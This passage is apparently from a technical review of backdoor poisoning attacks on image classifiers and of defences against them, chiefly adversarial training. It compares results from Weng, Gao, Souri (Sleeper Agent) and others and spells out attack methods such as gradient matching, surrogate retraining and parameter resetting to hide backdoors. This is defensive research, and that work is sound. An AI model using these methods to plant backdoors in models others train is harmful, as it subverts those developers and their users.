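With nλ = 10, a label of 1 and both similarities equal to 1, 5 copies shift the prediction by 0.33, 10 copies by 0.5 and 90 copies by 0.9. The first few copies therefore cause much of the shift, and each further copy adds less than the one before.

For a common kernel whose similarity falls with distance on a scale ℓ, Granziol also finds the slope of the prediction at the triggered picture:

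‖∇f(x₀)‖² = (r² / ℓ⁴) · (Δf(x₀))²

where r is the distance between the triggered picture and the poison. When the two are almost the same, the backdoor is strong but the slope is nearly zero. Defences that look for unusually steep directions can therefore miss it. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poison, triggered pictures from other classes did end up close to the target class in the last layer, at about a fifth to a third of the distance of clean pictures.

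The defence is Granziol's penalty on the squared gradient, with its weight set by κ. In the kernel model, the equation for the weights αᵢ becomes:

(K + λI + κG) α = y

K contains the similarities between training pictures, and G measures how steeply the prediction changes around them. Granziol measures the model's capacity by its effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent values it can fit:

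df(κ) = tr[ K (K + λI + κG)⁻¹ ]

As κ rises, this number falls and, by Granziol's theorem, the error on the training data rises. The penalty makes both the false labels and the true ones harder to fit.

A further theorem is about the trigger's direction v. If E_v is the model's average squared sensitivity in that direction, then during training:

E_v(t) ≤ E_v(0) · exp(−2καt)

as long as the parameters have at least some minimum influence, α, on that sensitivity (this α is a single number, not the weights above). A larger κ makes the sensitivity decay faster. But the proof follows only the effect of the penalty, while in real training the ordinary loss also acts and can restore sensitivity to a useful trigger.

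Another step in the theory looks doubtful. Granziol shows that the penalty acts like a larger ℓ, and concludes that this makes it harder for a triggered picture to count as nearly identical to the poison. But a larger ℓ makes any given distance smaller relative to ℓ, which seems to make it easier.

The experiments test the penalty on a 110-layer network, with a bright L-shaped trigger and false labels. These are the CIFAR results with 2% of the images poisoned and with random crops and flips:

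| Penalty κ | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 80.85 | 82.10 |
| 30,000 | 90 | 79.18 | 71.96 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.17 | 6.63 |
| 10,000 | 450 | 84.19 | 88.18 |
| 30,000 | 450 | 82.28 | 81.99 |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.05 | 70.68 |

In the short runs, the strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack but lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points compared with the weakest. Longer training at the same penalty regained 3.9 points, but the attack then succeeded 70.68% of the time. That is almost the same trade-off as in the short run with κ = 30,000. Granziol says that combining the penalty with augmentation produces networks immune to poisoning, but these figures don't support that claim.

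The proofs assume squared error and a fixed measure of similarity, so they apply only loosely to these deep networks, which learn their own features and usually train on a different loss. The theorem also does not establish that no defence can remove poison without losing capacity, because it concerns only this one penalty. The L-shaped trigger sets pixels to full brightness, far outside any usual ε, so its partial suppression is weak evidence about faint triggers or about adversarial training with a fixed radius.

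## Tests with triggers placed directly in the training images

Weng and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarial training makes image classifiers easier to backdoor, but Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that it can stop some backdoors almost completely. Both groups put the trigger itself into the training images, unlike in hidden-trigger attacks. Differences in the type of trigger mostly reconcile their results, but the two groups still contradict each other on how adversarial training with a radius of 16/255 affects backdoors that use a small patch.

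### A sticker in the corner

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Weng and colleagues used a 3 by 3 sticker in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They added it only to images from the target class and left all labels correct. They poisoned 2,500 images, which is 5% of the training set and half of the target class. They did not use a surrogate model to make the sticker easier to learn, because that could have interfered with the adversarial training they wanted to study. They then trained one ResNet-32 in the ordinary way and another adversarially at 8/255, with five search steps.

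The sticker trigger worked 64.1% of the time after ordinary training and 99.9% of the time after adversarial training. Its success rate rose from 17.2% to 67.2% on handwritten digits, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet with a sticker of 21 by 21 pixels. Adversarial training still improved robustness as usual, raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 48.9%.

The researchers then made the CIFAR-10 attack harder in several ways. The table gives the attack success rate in each case.

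| Trigger and poison | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 sticker, 5% poison | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| 2 by 2 sticker | 47.1 | 99.9 |
| Single pixel | 31.1 | 69.8 |
| 3 by 3 sticker, 2.5% poison | 30.8 | 95.4 |
| 3 by 3 sticker, 1% poison | 15.2 | 88.9 |
| 3 by 3 sticker in a random corner | 31.4 | 95.1 |
| Watermark | 84.2 | 90.9 |
| Blue removed from a 3 by 3 area | 33.5 | 72.4 |

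Adversarial training helped the attacker in every row, and it helped most when few images were poisoned. Poisoning only 1% of the images would have given an attacker a weak attack on an ordinary network but a strong one on an adversarially trained network.

Other forms of robust training had the same effect. Attack success was 99.9% when Weng and colleagues measured perturbations with the L2 norm, and 83.7% when they replaced PGD with a single search step. In their test with 0.5% poison, a training method with provable robustness guarantees raised attack success from 81.8% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%.

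The size of the increase is less certain than its direction, because the attack's success rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks varied widely. It was 52.6% on a network with twice as many filters and 99.6% on one with extra layers meant to remove noise from internal features. Those layers gave no robustness on their own, so a network can learn the sticker almost perfectly without being robust.

### Why a robust network might learn the trigger

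Weng and colleagues looked for the cause in saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction. The robust network's maps highlighted features that people also recognise, in line with earlier findings that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fragile features. A sticker is easily visible and always comes with the same label, so the researchers conclude that a network that relies on robust features will also tend to rely on the sticker.

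Their own experiment with blue values complicates this. The trigger, which sets the blue value of nine pixels to zero, is much harder to see than a sticker, and they describe such a trigger as non-robust from a human perspective. If robust networks preferred only conspicuous features, it should have done badly, but adversarial training more than doubled its success rate.

The explanation works better if "robust" means that a perturbation within the training radius can't erase the feature. Lowering a blue value from 120 to 0 changes it by 120 levels, 15 times the training radius, so the search can restore only a small part of the lost blue. By that measure the blue trigger is robust, except in areas that already had almost no blue. Because the change is also more than twice the training radius, the search creates no conflict between labels.

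Competition between features may also contribute. Turner and colleagues made clean-label triggers easier to learn by obscuring the natural features of the poisoned pictures. Adversarial training does something similar to every picture at every step. A network that can no longer use fragile features may rely more on a sticker that predicts the label. Weng and colleagues noted the resemblance between the two kinds of perturbation but did not test this idea.

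### Patches and whole-image patterns

Gao and colleagues repeated the patch experiment with a ResNet-18 and a 3 by 3 checkerboard. They poisoned 0.5% of the training set, again with correct labels, and varied the training radius from 4/255 to 16/255. Up to 12/255, a larger radius made the attack more successful, as the earlier work would suggest. At 12/255 the patch worked 100% of the time, and clean accuracy had already fallen to about 80%. The attack's success rate dropped close to 0% only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70%.

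A faint cartoon cat trigger, blended over the whole image, gave the opposite result. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training images and gave them false labels. Adversarial training at just 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 87.17%.

The cat pattern was larger than the training radius. Gao and colleagues give the blend ratio as 0.1 in the 2023 journal version of the study, which can shift a value by up to 25 levels. The three-premise argument therefore doesn't cover this result. But blending moves each value by only a tenth of the difference between picture and pattern. Where the difference is below 80 levels, the shift is below 8, which is twice the radius, so the search can still create a conflict over much of the picture.

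Stronger patterns needed a larger training radius. Training at 8/255 almost stopped the cat trigger at blend ratios up to 0.15 and greatly weakened it at 0.2. A faint wave pattern across the whole picture required 12/255 to bring attack success to about 0%, with clean accuracy at about 78%.

To deal with patches, Gao and colleagues switched to spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, searching for the distortion that raises the loss most. With a small movement budget, this reduced the patch's success rate from 100% to 3.03%, with clean accuracy at 84.21%. The researchers suggest that the movement distorts the patch enough to break its link with the label. The method was much less effective against the cat trigger, which still worked about 80% of the time.

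Random changes take far less computation than an adversarial search, so the study also tested whether they would work as well. These changes were image distortions for the patch and noise in the pixel values for the cat.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | No defence | 94.82 | 100.00 |
| Patch | Spatial adversarial training | 84.21 | 3.03 |
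| Patch | Random distortion, size 0.1 | 83.68 | 44.98 |
| Patch | Random distortion, size 0.15 | 80.49 | 9.89 |
| Blended cat | No defence | 94.50 | 98.47 |
| Blended cat | Adversarial training at 4/255 | 87.17 | 4.56 |
| Blended cat | Random noise, size 0.1 | 86.92 | 56.86 |
| Blended cat | Random noise, size 0.2 | 79.38 | 12.53 |

At about the same clean accuracy, the attack succeeded far less often with adversarial training. Random changes also worked to a degree, but only when they were large enough to lower accuracy by several more points.

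Mixing some random perturbation with the adversarial perturbation can help. When Gao and colleagues used 90% adversarial and 10% random perturbation, clean accuracy rose by one or two points and attack success hardly changed. With only 60% adversarial perturbation, the defence failed in most cases.

### The conflict at 16/255

Weng and colleagues tested more than one perturbation budget, so Gao and colleagues are not quite right to call the earlier findings incomplete because they "ignored the effects of perturbation budgets". In the supplement to their 2020 paper, Weng and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at 16/255 and found 100% attack success at a clean accuracy of 62.8%. On ImageNet, doubling the radius to 16/255 changed success only from 72.1% to 70.2%. So at the same radius, with a patch of the same size and correct labels, Weng and colleagues saw the attack succeed every time,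 while Gao and colleagues saw it fail almost completely.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **Amount of poison.** Weng and colleagues poisoned half of the target class, and Gao and colleagues a twentieth of it.
- **Network.** The ResNet-32 in the first study has far fewer filters per layer than the ResNet-18 in the second.
- **Pattern and target class.** The patches had different designs, and Gao and colleagues always used birds as the target. Turner and colleagues had found that the success of clean-label attacks varies greatly between classes.
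- **Training.** Gao and colleagues trained for 100 passes, with random crops and flips that can move a corner patch or cut it off.

The amount of poison is the most plausible of these. A network trained at 16/255 struggles to learn anything, but if half of a class carries the sticker, the sticker gives it a very easy way to classify 2,500 pictures. It may lose little by ignoring the sticker when only 250 pictures carry it. Later tests by Gao and colleagues also suggest that the amount matters, since spatial training defended against most patch attacks with false labels but not those with 10% poison. Still, 250 pictures were enough for 100% success at 12/255, so the explanation has to account for the attack's sudden collapse between 12/255 and 16/255.

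The other differences look like weaker explanations. Doubling the number of filters left attack success at 99.8% in Weng and colleagues' experiments at 8/255, and placing the sticker in random corners lowered it only to 95.1%. The larger search also cannot simply have erased the patch, because a black-and-white checkerboard typically changes pixel values by 100 levels or more, well above twice the training radius (32 levels).

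The evidence for the drop is also weak. The radii in the second study go no higher than 16/255, and Gao and colleagues say in one place that the decline starts above 16/255 and in another that it is nearly complete at 16/255. Training one network at several radii between 12/255 and 20/255, with both amounts of poison, would show whether the decline is real and what causes it. The answer is less important to a defender, because spatial training stopped the same patch with about 14 points more clean accuracy.

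### Combining two kinds of adversarial training

A defender rarely knows whether the attacker will use a patch or a whole-image pattern. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two defences in composite adversarial training, which moves pixels and changes their values by up to 2/255. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks: three patches with false labels, the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, two blended patterns and WaNet.

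The tests compared adversarial training with four other defences. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images. Neural attention distillation repairs a trained model using a second network fine-tuned on clean images. DPSGD limits the influence of each training image and adds noise to the gradients. Anti-backdoor learning picks out suspicious images early in training and then makes the network unlearn them.

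| Defence | Needs clean images | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean attack success (%) | Highest attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.41 | 97.24 | 100.00 |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 92.17 | 79.00 | 99.92 |
| Neural attention distillation | Yes | 88.20 | 7.77 | 18.62 |
| DPSGD | No | 70.74 | 75.51 | 99.92 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | No | 80.48 | 61.16 | 98.83 |
| Composite adversarial training | No | 81.60 | 2.44 | 5.48 |

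Composite training was the only defence that kept every attack's success rate below 6%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 12.8 points. Neural attention distillation lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points and left an average attack success rate of 7.77%. A defender with a small set of trusted images might reasonably prefer distillation. Without such images, composite training was clearly the best of the five defences.

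Composite training reduced clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100, from a mean of 75.89% to 56.18%. Mean attack success fell from 97.85% to 5.46%, but one blended pattern still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

In the journal version, Gao and colleagues doubled both budgets, to 4/255 for pixel values and 0.05 for movement, and mixed in some random perturbation. Almost every attack then had a success rate below 10%. The wave pattern stayed above that level, although the defence greatly weakened it. Patches also kept some effect when 5% or 10% of the images were poisoned. An adaptive attack using hidden-trigger poison failed against plain adversarial training at 8/255, but the researchers suspect that the attack's optimisation problem was too hard to solve well.

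### False labels and the limits of a norm

Backdoors planted with a patch and false labels can also survive adversarial training. In *AEGIS*, Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) added a small square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images a false label, and trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with an L2 radius of 0.5. The attack succeeded 82.58% of the time with the square and 99.85% of the time with a version split between two corners. Clean accuracy stayed at about 90%, almost the same as for a robust network trained without poisoned images.

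The study reports no success rates for ordinary networks trained on the same poisoned data, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training strengthened these backdoors. It shows that a network can be robust within a small L2 radius and still have a backdoor triggered by a patch. Changing just nine pixels can produce a perturbation with an L2 size of up to 5.20, ten times the training radius.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives theoretical conditions under which adversarial training should work against false labels. The attacker picks a trigger from a known set of changes, none of which alters an input's true class, and the defender trains against the same set. If the attacker adds a trigger to a spam email and labels it "not spam", adversarial training can add the same trigger to other spam emails that are correctly labelled. With enough poisoned examples,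 no classifier in this setting can fit both sets of labels, so the worst-case training loss stays high.

The defender can use the worst-case loss to check for a backdoor. If the loss is higher than it would be on clean data, the training set probably contains a backdoor. If it is low, the classifier is also robust to the trigger. Both conclusions require that the perturbations the defender trains against include the attacker's trigger, and that a classifier can reach a low worst-case loss on clean data. Deep networks on CIFAR-10 meet the second condition poorly, since even good ones misclassify many test images under attack.

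An experiment in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) closely matches this theory. With ordinary training, the backdoor worked every time at all four poisoning levels, the lowest of which was 5%. With PGD training, it worked between 0% and 5% of the time. The poison was also detectable, because the share of training examples that the robust model got wrong under attack rose from 9% without poison to 13% at the lowest level and 41% at the highest. This happened because the robust model was not learning the false labels. Its error on clean test data rose much less, from 2% to 6%.

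This is the reverse of what Weng and colleagues found, and the labels probably account for part of the difference. When an image of a bird with a sticker is correctly labelled, the sticker and the bird both predict the same label, so the worst-case loss doesn't reveal a problem. The *AEGIS* results show that false labels aren't enough, and that the training must also cover the trigger.

### Finding a backdoor in a robust network

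If a program changes a picture until a robust network assigns it to a given class, the result often looks to a person like a member of that class. Soremekun and colleagues found that for a backdoored class, some of the results showed the trigger instead, which may help a defender find the backdoor after training.

The detector AEGIS checks each class in turn. It starts from 500 random training images and changes them to fit the class. It then records how the network's last hidden layer responds to these images and to real ones, and groups the responses by similarity. A clean class gives two groups, one of real images and one of generated images, so AEGIS treats a class with more than two groups as suspicious. Across 72 test settings, AEGIS identified the backdoored class in 70, with two false alarms among 648 clean classes.

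The poison in those tests had false labels and so differed strongly from the rest of its class. Clean-label poison, which keeps its correct label, is harder to separate. Weng and colleagues tested their own attack against an older filter that removes training images causing unusual activity inside a network. At a poison rate of 5%, the attacker had poisoned half of the target class, and 50.1% of the images the filter removed were poisoned. At a rate of 1%, those figures were 10% and 10.6%. Removing images from that class at random would have worked about as well.

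The two groups disagree about Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs a possible trigger from a finished model. Weng and colleagues used it to repair their robust CIFAR-10 network by fine-tuning on images containing the reconstructed trigger, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 0%. Soremekun and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for robust networks because it detects a backdoored class by its unusually small trigger, and a robust network can also react strongly to patches made from ordinary features. A patch with frog features, covering about 14% of the picture, made their network classify up to 84% of other images as frogs, though frogs weren't the backdoored class. The same kind of patch had no effect on an ordinary network.

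Both findings can be true, because repairing a model is a different task from deciding whether it has a backdoor. A defender who already suspects a certain class can remove a reconstructed trigger even if the method would raise false alarms about other classes.

### Triggers of 8/255 and 16/255

Most of the patches above exceed any practical training radius. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) limited both the poison and the trigger to 16/255 in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*. They tested eight clean-label attacks, including some that normally use a visible patch, on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 23% and 93% of the time.

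Adversarial training at 8/255 reduced the success rates of all eight attacks to between 10% and 15%, with clean accuracy between 83% and 85%. These rates overstate the attacks' effect because they include test images that already belonged to the target class. If those images were still classified correctly, the best attack misled only about 6% of the others. A trigger of 16/255 is exactly twice the training radius, so the search for perturbations during training could still work against the whole trigger.

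The strongest of the eight was the paper's own attack. Its trigger combines a perturbation over most of the picture, which misleads a network trained on clean data, with a simple pattern in the upper left corner, which a network learns quickly. Both parts are derived from ordinary networks, which may be why adversarial training defeats them. When Yu and colleagues took the defence into account while making the trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 15% to 34%, or from about 6% to 27% with the target class excluded. Clean accuracy was 84%, so a defender would not have noticed the attack.

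Adversarial training also lost more clean accuracy in this comparison than fine-tuning the finished model on clean images. Fine-tuning kept the success rates of the same eight attacks between 10% and 13%, with 85% to 90% clean accuracy. Like neural attention distillation, it requires images that the attacker could not access.

A more recent attack, Grond, did much better with an even smaller trigger. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) present it in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Grond uses the same faint pattern, limited to 8/255, for all pictures. The attacker computes the pattern on a surrogate model so that it already pushes pictures towards the target class, then adds it to correctly labelled pictures of that class. The attacker also controls the training and, after each pass, resets the parameters that react most strongly, which spreads the backdoor over the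 whole network.

| Network | Attack success before adversarial training (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Robust accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.04 | 89.69 | 88.56 | 62.24 |
| VGG16 | 90.10 | 85.78 | 85.64 | 59.75 |
| DenseNet121 | 81.07 | 64.30 | 86.67 | 58.66 |

Adversarial training reduced attack success by 4 to 17 points, although Xu, Koffas and colleagues conclude that it has no such effect. The reduction was far too small to provide effective protection.

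The robust accuracy in the table can't be the accuracy under the worst perturbation of 8/255, because the trigger is itself a perturbation of that size and misleads the ResNet-18 about 90% of the time. Robust accuracy at 8/255 could be at most about 20%. Either the evaluation used a smaller radius, or PGD failed to find the trigger. A smaller radius seems likely, because 88.56% is close to the clean accuracy that similar networks reach when trained at 4/255. In that case the trigger was about twice the training radius, as in the tests of Yu and colleagues, but here it survived adversarial training. An attacker who supplies the model has more power than one who only poisons 1% of the data, so Grond is weaker evidence about a defender who trains a network from scratch.

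## Sleeper Agent, an attack that retrains its own model, and the test against it

When the trigger is in the training images, adversarial training can add or remove part of the pattern that the attacker will use later. Sleeper Agent (Souri et al., 2021, revised 2022) keeps the trigger out of the training data. The attacker alters some pictures of the target class by at most 16/255 per pixel value and leaves their labels correct. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger, a colourful 8 by 8 patch, to pictures from one chosen source class.

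In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker altered 500 pictures, or 1% of the training set. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on this data assigned 85.27% of patched source-class pictures to the target class. Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered attack success to 52.83% and clean accuracy from 92.31% to 88.63%. The attacker prepares the poison by simulating the victim's training, and here the simulation used ordinary training, which matters when judging the defence's result.

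### A training problem inside an attack problem

The attacker has to choose the changes by their effect on a model that the victim hasn't trained yet. Souri and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

minimise over δ: the average of L(x + p, y_t, θ(δ)) over pictures x from the source class

where θ(δ) = arg min over θ of Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

Here p is the patch, y_t is the target class, and δᵢ is the poison perturbation added to training picture i. δᵢ is zero for every picture except those chosen for poisoning. The lower line describes the victim's ordinary training. The quantity in the upper line is small when the resulting model classifies patched pictures as y_t.

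An exact solution would require tracing the effect of every changed pixel through all of training, which is infeasible for a deep network. MetaPoison, an earlier approximation, traced only a few training steps at a time, but it still took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, according to *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020). That paper's own method, gradient matching, takes about as long as one pass once the attacker has a trained model.

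Gradient matching relies on the fact that a picture affects training only through its gradient. Suppose the attacker wants patched dogs to pass for cats. Patched dogs labelled "cat" would teach the model this directly, but their labels would be false. The attacker instead alters genuine pictures of cats until their gradient points the same way as the gradient of the patched dogs would. With g_poison for the average gradient of the altered cats and g_adv for that of the patched dogs, the attacker minimises:

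1 − (g_poison · g_adv) / (‖g_poison‖ ‖g_adv‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

For example, if a model has only two parameters, and g_adv is (0.3, 0.4) and g_poison is (0.4, 0.3), their cosine similarity is 0.24/0.25 = 0.96. When the victim takes a training step of size 0.1 to fit the altered but correctly labelled cats, the loss on patched dogs labelled "cat" also falls, by about 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024, so the same step moves the model towards the backdoor.

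Geiping and colleagues match only the direction of the gradients because their length varies too much during training for the attacker to match it throughout. They used the method to make a model misclassify one particular picture. Souri and colleagues average g_adv over many patched pictures instead, so that the backdoor also works on new pictures from the source class.

### Influential pictures and stale poison

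Souri and colleagues added two techniques to gradient matching. One is to poison the target-class pictures with the largest gradients, because they influence the parameters most. With randomly chosen pictures and no further refinement, the attack succeeded 33.95% of the time. Choosing those with the largest gradients raised that to 63.49%.

The other technique addresses a weakness in the original method, which fits the poison to a surrogate trained on clean data and never updates the surrogate. The victim trains on the poisoned data, so its parameters and gradients move away from the surrogate's. In the two-parameter example, g_adv might change to (0.4, −0.3) later in training. If g_poison stays at (0.4, 0.3), the cosine drops from 0.96 to 0.28, and the altered cats then contribute little to the backdoor.

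To keep the poison up to date, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the current poisoned data at regular intervals, then continues to adjust the poison against the new parameters. The retraining factor T is the number of times the surrogate is retrained.

| Retraining factor (T) | Attack success rate (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.49 | 6.13 |
| 2 | 70.66 | 6.66 |
| 4 | 85.27 | 5.90 |
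| 8 | 86.48 | 6.26 |

Retraining the model four times (T = 4) raised the attack's average success rate by about 22 points, to 85%. Going from four to eight added only about one more point, so Souri and colleagues chose four to save computation. The standard errors are large because success depends heavily on which two classes the attacker picks. Most trials at T = 4 had a success rate above 95%, so a minority of weak trials must have lowered the average. The rise from T = 0 to T = 2 could be due to chance, but the rise from T = 0 to T = 4 is about two and a half times its standard error. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, retraining twice raised the success rate from 22% to 44%.

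Retraining also helped when the attacker chose pictures at random, raising the attack's success rate from 33.95% to 59.42%. Souri and colleagues also measured the cosine between the two gradients during the victim's own training. They found that the gradients stayed much better aligned when the attacker had used both techniques, which supports their explanation of why retraining works.

An attacker can also fit the poison to several surrogates at once. With four ResNet-18 surrogates, the attack success rate was 74.81% without retraining and 88.45% with it. Using several surrogates thus recovers part of the success lost by not retraining, but adds little when the attacker does retrain.

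### How the poison bound and the victim's network affect success

The attack weakens steadily as the poison bound shrinks. These results are for 500 poisoned pictures, T = 4 and no defence.

| Poison bound | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.32 |
| 10/255 | 55.75 |
| 12/255 | 63.31 |
| 14/255 | 78.03 |
| 16/255 | 85.27 |

The number of poisoned pictures matters about as much. At 16/255, the success rate was 24.71% with 50 pictures, 49.76% with 100 and 72.48% with 250. The design of the patch hardly matters. With a new randomly generated patch for each trial, the success rate was 82.05%.

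A mismatch between surrogate and victim has a much larger effect. In the experiments above, the attacker knew the victim's type of network but not its starting parameters. Poison prepared on a single ResNet-18 succeeded only 29.10% of the time against MobileNetV2 and 31.96% against VGG11, two networks with quite different structures, compared with 72.92% and 75.15% for poison prepared on the matching type. Using several types of network as surrogates recovered part of the loss. Average success was 53.60% when the victim's type was not among them and 73.30% when it was.

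### PGD training at 4/255

In the test of adversarial training, attack success fell by 32.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.7. Souri and colleagues give no standard error for the defended result. If that error is similar to those in their other experiments, which are mostly between 4 and 10 points, the drop in attack success is too large to be due to chance.

No existing guarantee covers this result, because the patch and the poison both exceed the training radius. The defence must have worked by changing what the network learned from the poisoned pictures, which could have happened in at least two ways.

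The search may have weakened the poison, since it can undo up to 4 of the 16 levels, leaving 12. Poison bounded at 12/255 succeeded 63.31% of the time against ordinary training, somewhat more than the 52.83% in the test. The comparison is crude, because poison designed for 12/255 differs from a stronger poison with 4 levels removed. But with standard errors of around 9 points, weaker poison could explain most or all of the effect.

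The surrogate may also have been a poor model of the victim. Adversarial training gives a network different parameters and gradients, so poison fitted to an ordinary surrogate may not match the victim. Changing only the network type lowered the attack's success by more than 40 points, so a mismatch could easily account for a drop of 32 points.

If adversarial training weakens the poison, it would still help against an attacker who knows about the defence. But if it works only because the attacker's surrogate doesn't match the defender's model, the protection would last only until the attacker trains the surrogate adversarially too.

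### What the test leaves open

Souri and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained surrogate. Such a surrogate could make a considerable difference, judging by Yu and colleagues' attack, which succeeded more than twice as often when it took adversarial training into account.

They also didn't test the defence against poison made without retraining, so the published results don't show whether retraining still helps the attacker against a defended network. Retrained poison succeeded 52.83% of the time against the defended network, and unretrained poison succeeded 63.49% of the time against an ordinary one. Comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because only the first was measured with the defence. Unretrained poison might also succeed about half the time against the defended network, in which case retraining would have gained the attacker nothing. But if the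 defence reduced both success rates by the same proportion, unretrained poison would succeed about 39% of the time, and retraining would still add about 13 points.

The test covers a single radius, and the effect of other radii is hard to predict. A larger radius undoes more of the poison. A radius of 8/255 would cover half of the bound, and in experiments by Zhu and colleagues on poison that ruins a whole model, covering half was enough to restore most of the accuracy. It would also lower clean accuracy to around 80% on a network of this size. But Gao and colleagues found that a patch placed directly in the training images became more effective as the radius grew to 12/255, so a larger radius may not be safer. A radius of 2/255 would be worth testing too, since it lowers accuracy very little.

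### The other defences in the same paper

Souri and colleagues tried eight other defences on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They ran two of these, adversarial neuron pruning and anti-backdoor learning, at several strengths, and the table gives the mildest setting for each.

| Defence | How it works | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.31 | 85.27 |
| PGD at 4/255 | Trains on worst-case perturbations | 88.63 | 52.83 |
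| Spectral signatures | Removes training images with unusual internal features | 89.94 | 37.17 |
| Activation clustering | Groups training images by internal activity and removes suspicious ones | 72.38 | 15.17 |
| DP-SGD | Limits each image's influence and adds noise to the gradients | 70.00 | 13.14 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two images | 91.32 | 69.75 |
| STRIP | Rejects test images whose prediction stays certain under heavy overlays | 92.23 | 62.68 |
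| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a class with an unusually small trigger | 92.31 | 85.27 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Removes neurons that are sensitive to changes in the parameters | 80.05 | 51.03 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Makes the network unlearn suspicious images | 87.53 | 70.72 |

Spectral signatures gave 1.3 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training and an attack success rate 15.7 points lower. The second difference is less certain, because the success rate with spectral signatures has a standard error of 10 points, but neither result favours adversarial training. Filtering with spectral signatures also avoids the search for perturbations, though the defender has to decide in advance how many suspicious images to remove and then train the network a second time without them.

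DP-SGD and activation clustering nearly stopped the attack, but each lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points or more. Most users would reject a CIFAR-10 model with 70% accuracy.

Adversarial training compares well with the remaining defences that alter the network. Pruning reached nearly the same attack success but with 8.6 points less clean accuracy. Stronger pruning cut attack success to 17.77% but also cut clean accuracy to 50.47%. Anti-backdoor learning was worse on both measures even at its mildest, and after 20 passes of unlearning the attack still succeeded 59.51% of the time and clean accuracy was 64.55%. Neural Cleanse never identified the backdoored class.

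STRIP is harder to compare with the other defences. It seems to reduce accuracy very little, but it works by rejecting inputs, and its clean accuracy of 92.23% may exclude clean images that it rejects by mistake.

The paper concludes that all these defences trade accuracy for robustness and that none is attractive in practice. That slightly understates the value of spectral signatures, which more than halved the attack's success rate while lowering accuracy by 2.4 points.

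### Later tests of Sleeper Agent

Two defences from 2022 improved on those results. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) first took 500 pictures poisoned by gradient matching and looked for the smallest subset that would make the attack succeed by itself. For networks trained from scratch, only about 8% of the pictures were needed. A small perturbation can rarely turn a picture's gradient far enough to cause damage, and when it does, the gradient ends up unlike those of the rest of the picture's class.

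Their defence, EPIC, looks for such isolated pictures. Every few passes through the data, it selects a set of central pictures in each class, assigns every other picture to the central one with the most similar gradient, and drops any central picture that has no others assigned to it. Against 20 datasets poisoned with Sleeper Agent, EPIC reduced attack success from 78.54% to 11.55% and clean accuracy from 94.42% to 88.28%. The final accuracy is close to that of adversarial training in the original test, but these networks lost 6.1 points rather than 3.7 because they trained for 200 passes and started from a higher accuracy.

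Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, add noise to the training images rather than removing any images. For each image, the defender searches for the largest perturbation that leaves the network's prediction nearly unchanged, which is close to the reverse of the search in adversarial training. The defender adds this perturbation to the image, along with fresh random noise on every training pass. Poison depends on a precisely tuned gradient, so even harmless changes can disrupt it.

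They compared the two methods on 24 datasets poisoned with Sleeper Agent, with networks trained for 40 passes.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56 | 83.48 |
| EPIC, mild setting | 89.56 | 23.93 |
| EPIC, stronger setting | 86.21 | 9.10 |
| Friendly noise with uniform random noise | 90.36 | 34.53 |
| Friendly noise with two-valued random noise | 89.76 | 21.52 |

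Friendly noise combined with two-valued noise, which shifts each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, reduced clean accuracy by only 1.8 points and cut the attack's success rate by about three quarters. This defence and the mild form of EPIC both look considerably better than adversarial training at 4/255. In a further run, apparently with 80 passes, the attack was stronger, succeeding 91.72% of the time without a defence and 31.20% with friendly noise.

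The comparison also lists spectral signatures, activation clustering, DP-SGD, strong augmentation and STRIP. The scores and standard errors for these defences match those Souri and colleagues reported to the second decimal, so they appear to have been copied rather than measured again. The ranking of spectral signatures above adversarial training therefore still depends on one set of experiments.

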